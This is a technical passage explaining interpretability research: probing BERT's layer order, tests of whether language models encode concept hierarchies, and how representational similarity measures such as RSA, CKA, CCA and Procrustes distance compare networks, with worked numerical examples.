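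Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth.

The vocabulary did not force this result, because the tasks' expected layers could have come out in any order. But the method could only order the chosen tasks. If BERT also performs a step that linguists have no name for, the method could not place it in the sequence.

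Tenney and colleagues report that the order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then switched to an organisation (the team) only after identifying it as the thing being smoked. Information about meaning was also spread over most of the network, so a single expected layer describes it poorly.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings but disputed the explanation. They noticed that the tasks differ in context length, the number of words a probe has to span to make its prediction. Long spans may need more layers whatever the task, so a task could appear to be processed in later layers simply because its dataset contains many long examples.

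They grouped the test examples for seven of the tasks by length. Within every length range, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than recognising named entities. Yet if all the parsing examples span at least nine words and all the entity examples span three to five, parsing appears to happen later. To remove this effect for two tasks t₁ and t₂, the researchers applied one task's distribution of lengths to both:

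Σ_c [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁),

where E(c, t) is the expected layer of task t at length c, and P(c | t₁) is the share of task t₁'s examples with that length. For some pairs of tasks this correction reversed the order. In one case it changed the gap between them by 1.24 layers, a large amount in a 12-layer model.

By choosing the lengths freely for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Some of these rankings require extreme datasets that nobody would use in practice, and seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so most could not be produced with BERT. Even so, the original order is weak evidence that the type of task determines the layer. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) also challenged this claim in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, arguing that layers alone cannot explain how BERT is organised.

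*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) provides evidence on the other side. It found a similar order in BERTje, a Dutch model, and pipeline-like behaviour in a multilingual one. Its results for parts of speech and dependencies were consistent across datasets, which suggests the probes were not overly sensitive to the data. But it also found that nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in later layers while other categories were less affected, a difference that a single score for "part of speech" hides.

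Comparing more networks may not remove the effect of context length. If long examples need more layers in every model, two models tested on the same datasets will show the same order even if neither follows the pipeline. Researchers would have to match the lengths of the examples before treating this agreement as evidence of a shared organisation.

### Hierarchies inside language models

The strongest reply to the argument is that networks often share our hierarchies, so a hierarchical vocabulary might describe them well. Sakata and colleagues tested whether four language models share our hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One location chain runs from Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia.

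For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the activations for a specific item, s, to those for its more general parent:

R(s) = Ws + b.

They ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Asia". They then assigned each new item to the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the item's activations, and called the share of correct assignments "accuracy". They also tested whether the model uses these directions. Given the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany and checked whether the model then assigned Germany a higher probability. They called the success rate "causality".

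On the items that all four models knew, accuracy ranged from 0.53 for research topics in one model to 0.98 for organisations in another. The maps also worked on parts of the hierarchy that the researchers had held back. They trained the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, for instance, and tested them on Asia and Africa. The results for organisms show how much the choice of score matters:

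| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Qwen3 14B is slightly more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but changing the directions rarely changes Qwen's answer. Comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the two models represent the hierarchy similarly.

These results are good evidence that the models encode the relations, but weaker evidence that they organize concepts by this hierarchy rather than another. Sakata and colleagues kept only items for which a model had chosen the correct parent in a multiple-choice question, which removes many of the cases where the model might group things differently. They also did not test a rival taxonomy. In one error on Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. This might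 be noise, or the model might partly group animals by where they live, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

A map trained on one domain was often still accurate on another, but its directions were much less effective at changing the model's answers there. The models therefore seem to use different directions for the hierarchy of places and the hierarchy of people.

Nava and Wyart propose that language models would share such hierarchies because related words tend to appear near each other in text. In their theory, how often two words co-occur, relative to how common each word is, depends on average only on the distance between them in WordNet, and falls as that distance grows.

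Four of their words are enough to show the idea. Flower and tree are kinds of plant, and bird and fish are kinds of animal. Let a be a word's value with itself, b its value with its neighbour in the same branch and c its value with a word from the other branch, with a > b > c. In the order flower, tree, bird, fish, the matrix is

M =
[ a b c c ]
[ b a c c ]
[ c c a b ]
[ c c b a ].

Multiplying M by (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, scales that vector by a + b − 2c. Multiplying M by (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flowers from trees, scales that vector by a − b. The first multiplier is larger by 2(b − c). Simple word vectors can be built from the directions with the largest multipliers, so the broad division accounts for more of their variance than the narrow one. Nava and Wyart prove a similar result for larger category trees that also include the general terms.

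They tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet, using word vectors built from co-occurrence and the vectors with which Gemma 2B, a small language model, turns its final activations into word probabilities. Both matched the theory much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. The co-occurrence model also reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had found in language models, in which the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is roughly at right angles to the vector for "animal". The pattern therefore doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

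This weakens the premise that networks need not share a vocabulary's hierarchy, at least for language models trained on similar text. If the text itself contains the hierarchy, finding it in two models isn't merely an effect of the researchers' labels. However, the test used only words with a single relevant meaning and parts of WordNet that form regular trees, where the theory should work best. Nava and Wyart also point out that other attributes of words, such as number, season and location, shape the vectors. A vocabulary based on any of these might fit just as well.

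Fedzechkina and colleagues looked for hierarchies in individual neurons of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They called a neuron an expert for a concept if its activation alone distinguished sentences about that concept from other sentences well enough. They then counted how many of the experts for "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal".

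In the largest model, the overlap between general concepts and their specific ones was 42 per cent, ranging across ten domains from 32 per cent for occupations to 76 per cent for sports. The overlap was never above 10 per cent when the researchers paired each general concept with random specific ones, and it stayed below 15 per cent when they used a coherent group from another domain, such as "animal" with "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". The smaller models gave similar results, although all three had learned from the same text in the same order.

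The two controls rule out chance, but they don't distinguish hierarchy from relatedness. Sentences about dogs and sentences about animals have a lot in common, so the same neurons may respond to both without representing one as a kind of the other. A stricter control would replace "animal" with a related word that isn't a more general category, such as "zoo". This is worth checking because, in the paper's results, "dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than with "animal".

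### When the prompt changes the hierarchy

A network may also have no single hierarchy to compare. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, gave language models a new order for familiar concepts, such as a week that begins with Wednesday followed by Monday. They then read the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them for each day and used RSA to compare the days' arrangement with two templates, one for the usual order and one for the new order. The template for N items in a cycle is

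T(i, j) = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|),

so neighbouring days are 1 apart and, in a seven-day week, no two days are more than 3 apart.

In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average correlation over ten scrambled weeks was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. Months and clock hours gave similar results. When the prompt instead arranged the seven days as a tree, their positions reflected depth in the tree, with correlations of 0.67 in Gemma and 0.68 in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

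Among smaller models, the usual order of the days still dominated in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 8B did not form the new order at all. A large and a small model could therefore look alike when the prompt doesn't specify an order but differ when it does. The result also depends on which token's activations researchers examine. In the large Gemma model, activations at the day's own token still followed the usual order, and the new order appeared only later in the sentence.

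The tree experiments show another problem with templates. In trees built from meaningless tokens, items at the same depth were close together, while parents and their children were the furthest apart. A template based on the number of steps between items would place parents and children close together. It could therefore miss this structure completely, even though depth had a correlation of about 0.9 with the arrangement in small trees. David and Fomin report a strong effect of depth but only a limited effect of branches, so even the successful depth template describes only part of a tree.

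For these prompts, networks clearly need not share the vocabulary's hierarchy, since the same model can arrange the same words in a ring or a tree. The models may still have a stable default hierarchy. David and Fomin leave open whether the prompt creates a new structure or rearranges a stored one.

### Testing a vocabulary against its rivals

The most direct remedy is to try several taxonomies. David and Fomin compared the arrangement of the weekdays with all 5,040 possible orders and found that the order in the prompt fitted best. Most vocabularies have too many possible arrangements to check them all, but researchers can usually name some plausible alternatives. For animals, they might compare a biological taxonomy with groupings by habitat, size or use to people. If the ranking of two networks reverses when the taxonomy changes, as it does for A and B, neither ranking describes the networks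 in general.

It is often better to fit the rival templates together than to choose a winner. In the four-input example, the squared distances are exactly

- 16 × kind + 4 × colour in A, and
- 4 × kind + 16 × colour in B.

Unlike either correlation, these weights show what the networks share and how they differ. The approach is less reliable when the templates overlap, as biological groups and habitats do, because several sets of weights may then fit almost equally well.

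Shuffled taxonomies test only whether a score is higher than it would be with arbitrary labels. The shuffled version should keep the number of levels and the size of each branch, since both can affect the score. The test also needs enough inputs. Four inputs can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, which give A correlations of 0.97, −0.28 and −0.69. The kind template has the highest correlation, but a random choice would pick it one time in three. Even with thousands of inputs, the test can only rule out meaningless groupings, which are much easier to beat than a sensible rival taxonomy.

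Researchers should also report what the vocabulary leaves unexplained in each network. The kind template on its own leaves 6 per cent of the variation in A's squared distances unexplained and 92 per cent in B's. These figures show that the template captures little of B's structure, whereas a score of −0.28 could suggest that B has little structure. Horta and colleagues could similarly report how many clusters their method deleted for lack of a WordNet category, and users of a tool like CAN could report the share of neurons that match no concept well. If that share is much larger in one network, a low score may mean only that the vocabulary covers less of that network.

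## Similarity measures that name no concepts

Researchers can compare two whole representations with a similarity measure, which gives a single number, instead of scoring a list of concepts. The measure needs only the matrices X and Y, so nobody has to decide which concepts to include or how to arrange them. Every similarity measure ignores some changes to a representation and responds to others, so the choice of measure can determine whether two networks look alike. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than thirty measures. Four of them illustrate the main ideas: RSA, CKA, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance.

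In the formulas below, every column of X and Y has a mean of zero. Researchers usually have to subtract each neuron's average activation to get this, but in networks A and B those averages are already zero.

### Comparing tables of similarities

The previous section used RSA to compare a network with a template. To compare two networks, we replace the template with the second network's distances:

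RSA(X, Y) = corr(d_X, d_Y),

where d_X lists the distance between every pair of rows in X. Researchers can choose both the type of distance and the type of correlation. With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores any shift, rotation, reflection or uniform scaling of a representation. If they use Spearman correlation, which considers only ranks, a score of 1 means that both networks put the pairs of inputs in the same order, from closest to furthest apart.

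When neuroscientists introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008, they measured how similar two inputs were by correlating their activations across neurons. Correlation subtracts each input's mean activation, as LayerNorm does, so rotating the activation space can change the result.

For A and B, the squared distances have a Pearson correlation of −0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5. The two pairs that differ in both kind and colour are furthest apart in each network, but the other pairs fall in a different order.

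CKA uses inner products rather than distances. The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' activations. Linear CKA compares this table with the second network's:

CKA(X, Y) = Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F).

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA essentially measures the angle between the two tables, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains.

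In the four-input example, the red animal's inner products with the four inputs are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in A, and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The other three rows give the same total, so the numerator is 128. The squared entries in each table add up to 272, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47.

Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and centring the columns removes any shift. It ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional, so the representations differ only by these transformations and any unused dimensions. A score of 0 means that no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other.

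RSA and CKA both compare the networks' tables of similarities, but for the same data RSA gives −0.04 and CKA gives 0.47. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the two measures become equivalent if RSA includes a centring step. In the example, we take each network's full table of squared distances, including the zero distance from each input to itself, and subtract the row and column means. The cosine between the two centred tables is 0.47, the same as CKA.

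CKA can also replace the inner product with another similarity measure, called a kernel. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a narrow radial basis function (RBF) kernel emphasises which inputs are close neighbours rather than the overall arrangement. It also warns that the usual estimate of CKA can be too high when there are few inputs. In the corrected version, a score near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance.

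### Aligning the two representations

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in each network such that the two sums are as highly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v.

It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and continues until it has one pair for each of the p neurons in the narrower layer. A common summary is the mean squared correlation:

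CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²) / p.

CCA's weights can undo any invertible linear map, so applying such a map doesn't change the score, even if it stretches one direction more than another. A score of 1 means that any pattern one can read linearly from the narrower layer can also be read linearly from the wider one. The CCA score between A and B is 1 because their first numbers are perfectly correlated, and so are their second numbers.

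Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best one:

P(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖_F = √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*),

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖_*, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. If the layers have different widths, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. A distance of 0 means that one representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance responds to overall size unless researchers scale both representations first.

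For A and B, XᵀY is 8 times the identity matrix, so the best rotation leaves A unchanged. The squared distance is 20 + 20 − 32 = 8, and the distance is 2.83. If we first scale both representations to a Frobenius norm of 1, the distance is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Best score and its meaning | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1: same order of distances | 0.5 |
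| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1: same inner products, up to scale | 0.47 |
| CCA | Shift and any invertible linear map | 1: same linearly readable patterns, for equal widths | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0: same shape | 0.63 |

### Why Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA

An earlier argument for CCA was that a network's next layer can undo any invertible linear map, so a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Kornblith and colleagues objected that a measure with this property cannot distinguish representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If X and Y each have one row per input and their rows are linearly independent, some invertible matrix M turns X into Y. A measure that ignores M must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third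 representation. With four inputs and centred columns, any two layers with three linearly independent neurons have a CCA of 1, even if one layer contains random numbers. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

Their other objection is the one described earlier, that scale carries information. CCA gives the same score to two networks that agree only on the directions along which activations vary most as to two that agree only on very weak ones. CKA treats the cases differently. If uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and vⱼ and μⱼ are those of YYᵀ, then

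- CCA = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p
- CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²).

The eigenvectors are patterns over the inputs, such as kind or colour, and each eigenvalue measures how much the activations vary along its pattern. CCA counts all patterns equally, whereas CKA weights each pair of patterns, one from A and one from B, by the product of their eigenvalues. In A the eigenvalues are 16 for kind and 4 for colour, and in B they are 4 for kind and 16 for colour. The numerator of CKA is therefore 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128.

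Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about 11 per cent of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent for mean squared CCA and 1.4 per cent for CCA with unsquared correlations. Two variants of CCA that give less weight to minor directions scored between 9.9 and 15.1 per cent.

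This is strong evidence for CKA on that task, but CKA was not always better on another architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens. With activations taken straight after the attention and feed-forward operations, mean squared CCA identified the right sublayer 95.3 per cent of the time and linear CKA 86.0 per cent. With activations taken after a step that rescales each coordinate separately, CKA was right 95.6 per cent of the time and CCA 87.8 per cent. Accuracy for CCA was also 87.8 per cent immediately before that step, because rescaling coordinates does not affect CCA.

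The researchers also found that two of the image networks shared about ten directions in the last layer before the output, the same as the number of image classes they were trained to recognise. A high CKA score can therefore depend on a few strong patterns.

Sensitivity to scale also has a drawback. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function even when their linear CKA is close to zero, because linear CKA depends on how strongly a network represents each feature and how many copies of it the network has. If we replace every 2 in networks A and B with a 10, CKA falls from 0.47 to 0.02, although a linear readout could still recover kind and colour perfectly from either network. Duplicating a feature has the same effect as scaling it. For example, a network with four neurons for kind and one for colour, all with values of +1 or −1, has the same table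 of inner products as A.

### From a decoding target to CKA

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these measures to linear probes. They start with a target z, a list of one number per input. For example, the target for kind is +1 for each animal and −1 for each vehicle. They then find the best linear readout of z from each network and compare the two readouts.

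A readout from X is a weighted sum of its neurons, Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose w to maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term rewards a readout that matches the target, and the second penalises the readout according to a matrix G(X). Most of the penalties considered have the form G(X) = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the activations. The number a sets the penalty on the variance of the readout, and b the penalty on the size of the weights. With a = 1 and b > 0, this gives the same weights as ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model while keeping its weights small.

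The best weights are w* = (1/n) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz. Multiplying by X gives the readout itself:

Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) X G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ.

K_X is a square matrix with one row per input. It turns any target into the network's best readout of that target, and K_Y does the same for the second network. The inner product of the two readouts is

⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = zᵀK_X K_Y z.

This compares the networks on one target. To compare them on many, Harvey and colleagues treat z as random and average the inner product over its distribution:

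E⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z = E[zzᵀ].

The matrix K_z describes which targets count most in the average. If it is the identity matrix, a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have the same expected square. Labelling each input +1 or −1 by a coin toss, for example, produces such targets.

When K_z is the identity, the average is Tr(K_X K_Y). Penalising only the size of the weights (a = 0) makes K_X proportional to XXᵀ, and dividing the average by √(Tr(K_X²) · Tr(K_Y²)) then gives linear CKA. Penalising only the variance of the readout (a = 1 and b = 0) makes the same normalised average equal to the mean squared CCA, provided the layers have the same width and invertible covariance matrices.

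Colour is weaker than kind in A, so a readout needs twice the weight to read it at the same strength. CKA penalises the larger weight, so colour contributes less to A's readouts. CCA penalises only the size of the output, so colour counts as much as kind. Combining the two penalties equally, with G(X) = ½C + ½I, gives A and B a score of 0.90.

### Four answers for the same two networks

We can check the theorem on A and B by setting a = 0 and b = 1. The table shows each network's readout for three targets, where k is kind and c is colour. The last column gives the inner product divided by the lengths of the two readouts.

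| Target | Readout from A | Readout from B | Inner product | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 4k | k | 16 | 1 |
| c | c | 4c | 16 | 1 |
| k + c | 4k + c | k + 4c | 32 | 0.47 |

The inner products separate the targets only after normalisation. Before normalisation, the last one is twice as large only because the target k + c has twice the squared length of k or c.

For linear CKA, we average over all targets before normalising. Four inputs have 16 possible labellings with +1 and −1. Across all 16, the inner products between A's and B's readouts add up to 128, and the squared lengths of each network's own readouts add up to 272. This again gives 128/272 = 0.47. Some labellings add nothing to these sums, such as the one that groups the red animal with the blue vehicle, because neither network can linearly separate that pair from the other two inputs and both readouts are zero.

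There are now four scores for A and B, and each correctly answers a different question:

- **Linear CKA, 0.47.** How closely do the readouts agree over all targets, if large weights are penalised? They agree only partly, because A's readouts emphasise kind and B's emphasise colour.
- **CCA, 1.** How closely do they agree if large weights are not penalised? They agree perfectly, because both networks contain kind and colour and nothing else.
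- **Kind as the only target, 1.** Do the networks order and space the inputs alike when we read out kind? They do. A's readout is four times as large, but normalisation removes this difference.
- **The single target k + c, 0.47.** Do the networks agree on a score that combines both properties equally? For the red animal, blue animal, red vehicle and blue vehicle, the target is 2, 0, 0 and −2. A's readout is 5, 3, −3 and −5, while B's is 5, −3, 3 and −5. They agree on the red animal and blue vehicle but give the other two inputs opposite signs.

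The networks score 1 on kind and 1 on colour but only 0.47 on the even average, because CKA adds up the readouts before it normalises them. Normalising each target separately and then averaging kind and colour would give 1. CKA therefore responds to the relative strength of the two properties, which a separate score for each concept can hide.

### A vocabulary as another choice of K_z

The formula suggests that similarity measures do not avoid choosing concepts. They weight all targets on the input set evenly, whereas a concept vocabulary weights a few. If the vocabulary has m concepts with labels z₁, …, z_m and weights p₁, …, p_m, the corresponding matrix is

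K_z = p₁z₁z₁ᵀ + … + p_m z_m z_mᵀ.

This interpretation is an inference from the formula, not a claim that Harvey and colleagues make. They do suggest that comparing networks on a fixed target may help test specific hypotheses, and they ask which sets of targets might make sense in particular contexts. In an appendix, they consider distributions in which similar inputs tend to have similar target values, so they do not treat the identity matrix as the only reasonable choice.

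If we normalise the weighted average in the same way as CKA, we can see how the score depends on the vocabulary. With one concept for kind and one for colour, A and B score 0.47. In the previous section's five-concept vocabulary, four concepts divide the inputs by kind, so K_z gives kind four times as much weight as colour, and the score rises to 0.55. With kind alone, the score is 1.

Weighting all possible targets evenly has the advantage that the score does not depend on anyone's list of concepts or taxonomy. Even with this weighting, linear CKA gives more influence to the patterns along which the networks' activations vary most. Most possible labellings of a large set of photographs also have no meaning to people, and a researcher who cares about one particular distinction may have little reason to weight every labelling equally.

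The similarity score also depends on the input set, since a target is a list of values for those inputs. Suppose we use eight inputs: three red animals, three blue vehicles, one blue animal and one red vehicle. Half are still animals and half still red, but kind and colour are now correlated. Linear CKA between A and B rises from 0.47 to 0.64, although neither network has changed.

The theorem covers linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave classifiers for future work. It also compares the networks' readouts with each other rather than with the correct labels, so it does not make CKA equivalent to a table of probe accuracies. Because the two kinds of score differ, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses both. Regression measures how well a target can be recovered from the activations, even if they vary little in the relevant direction,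 while linear CKA gives less weight to such directions. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), earlier work had already established that CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance concern linear readouts, and none of them was meant to show that two networks use the same mechanism.

### What a small Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance is not an average over targets, but Harvey and colleagues show that it limits how much the readouts can differ. Let D² be the average squared distance between the two networks' readouts when K_z is the identity. If K_X and K_Y each have a trace of 1, then

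P⁴ / R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R.

Here P is the Procrustes distance between the representations after the normalisation that the penalty implies. For the CKA penalty, this means scaling each representation to a Frobenius norm of 1. R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which measures how many directions the difference is spread over. It equals (Σ|δᵢ|)² / Σδᵢ², where the δᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y, and is at least 2 unless K_X and K_Y are identical.

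The upper bound means that D² never exceeds 2P², so if the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be close on average. For A and B, P² is 0.4 and R is 2, so the upper bound is 0.72, and D² equals it exactly.

A small D² does not guarantee a small Procrustes distance, because R may be large. Suppose half of each network's variance lies along one pattern that both share, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 patterns uncorrelated with everything in the other network. D² is then 0.005 and linear CKA is 0.99, but the Procrustes distance is 1, out of a maximum of 1.41. CKA multiplies the eigenvalues together, so one strong shared pattern outweighs 100 weak ones. The numerator of CKA squares the singular values of XᵀY, but Procrustes distance does not, so it gives the weak patterns more influence.

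*Contravariance Theory* states that high linear CKA does imply high similarity under a scaled version of Procrustes. Both results can hold if the number of patterns is limited and "high" means close enough to 1. In the example with 100 unshared patterns, increasing the common pattern's share of the variance from 50 to 91 per cent raises CKA from 0.99 to 0.9999 and reduces the Procrustes distance from 1 to 0.42. So the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 can matter when a representation has many weak directions.

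## What whole-space scores miss

A similarity measure can give a high score to two networks with different abilities and a low score to two networks trained on the same task. Experiments have traced such results to four causes: some features account for far more variance than others, the measures ignore how features are distributed across neurons, larger networks can score higher by chance, and every score depends on the inputs used to compute it.

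### Easy features take up most of the variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks on tasks where they knew exactly what each network had to compute. One network was a small multilayer perceptron with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The first output had to match one of the inputs. The second had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which is harder to learn because changing any one of the four flips the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise. After training, both outputs were correct on all the held-out inputs.

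The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations each feature explained. The network computes both answers from this layer in the same way, with a linear classifier. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses these results for neuroscientists, reports over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one.

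The network did use the hard feature. Adding or subtracting the average difference between the activations for "odd" and "even" flipped the network's odd-or-even answer on every input without changing its easy answer. But with only the two directions along which the activations varied most, the network still got the easy answer right every time, while its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

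In the four-input example, network A represents both kind and colour, with four times as much variance for kind. Its CKA is 0.97 with a network that represents only kind, and 0.24 with one that represents only colour. If kind had ten times the variance of colour, close to the ratio in the perceptron, the scores would be 0.995 and 0.10, and A would be almost identical by CKA to a network that cannot tell red from blue.

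Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. They trained perceptrons on different pairs of features, with five random starts for each pair. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance made little difference.

Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance, which partly explains the gap. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in different ways. To report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network could first compute "at least one" and "both", or "only the first" and "only the second". Either pair is enough to get the right answer, but no transformation turns one pair into the other, because they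 discard different information. Two networks can therefore solve the same hard task with activations that do not match. The gap vanished only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs.

A feature's frequency matters as well as its difficulty. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Easier features did not always take up more variance than harder ones. ResNets trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. Some perceptrons trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

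One could argue that the scores are right, since strength is a real property of a representation. In the perceptron, a smaller change to the activations flipped the hard answer. New classifiers trained on its activations also relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the label equally well. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this, including that a network trained on both tasks looks like one trained on the easy task because it performs some of the same computations. They worry that researchers will mistake a score based mostly on easy features for a description of everything the network computes.

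Switching to a measure that ignores strength, such as CCA, might not help. The perceptron has only two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. A measure that counted all directions equally would mostly compare directions that don't affect the answers.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that some important features may be hard to detect unless researchers already know what to look for. This counts in favour of predefined concepts, although somebody has to think of the feature first. Someone who suspects that a network tracks whether sums are odd or even can label the inputs and train a probe, which can read the feature accurately even if it accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance. Methods that learn features may miss it, because sparse autoencoders also prioritise whatever accounts for most of the variance.

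### Different neurons, same score

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance compare how two networks arrange the inputs. They do not measure what each neuron responds to. If we rotate network A's activations by 45 degrees, their CKA with the originals is 1, even though each neuron used to respond to one property and now responds to both. The cosine between the two neurons' activation vectors over the four inputs rises from 0 to 0.6.

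*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) tested whether this matters in trained networks, using three-layer convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra term in the training loss. The extra term pulled together neurons that responded most to the same digit, so that they formed separate clusters. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. To compare how the neurons were organised, the researchers used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances between neurons in one network can match those in another.

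| Measure | Ordinary training | Clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes score with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap of attributions | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three rows show no significant differences. The fall in the fourth row is unsurprising, since the training was designed to change how the neurons were organised. The attributions are better evidence, because they estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. They overlapped less in the clustered networks, which suggests that these networks used more specialised neurons for each digit. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits was significant but small.

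The paper also selected subsets of neurons recorded from the mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5 per cent had near-maximum similarity to the whole population, and RSA and CKA scores stayed near the maximum even when the neurons were chosen at random. The subsets did differ on one test, which used a classifier that labels each input by its nearest neighbours. In one set of recordings, its accuracy fell from 0.80 for neurons spread across the population to 0.20 for neurons taken from a few local groups.

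Researchers have good reason to ignore rotations if they want to know what a later layer could read from two representations. But CKA cannot show whether two networks use the same internal circuits. The paper does not claim that its own measure can either, and recommends using it alongside the usual scores.

### Scores that rise with network size

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model the matching captions, so that each pair supplies one row of X and one row of Y. Huh and colleagues found that the scores rose with the models' capability.

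*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that much of this rise could come from size alone. The first problem is width. Two unrelated representations do not have a CKA of zero when there are few inputs. For random numbers with the same variance in every direction, n inputs and d neurons in each layer, CKA is roughly

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two layers of 1,024 random neurons would score about 0.5, and two layers of 4,096 would score about 0.8. Activations in trained networks usually vary along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but these scores still tend to rise with layer width.

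The second problem is that the reported score can depend on how deep the models are. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the highest score expected by chance will tend to be larger for the 32-layer models.

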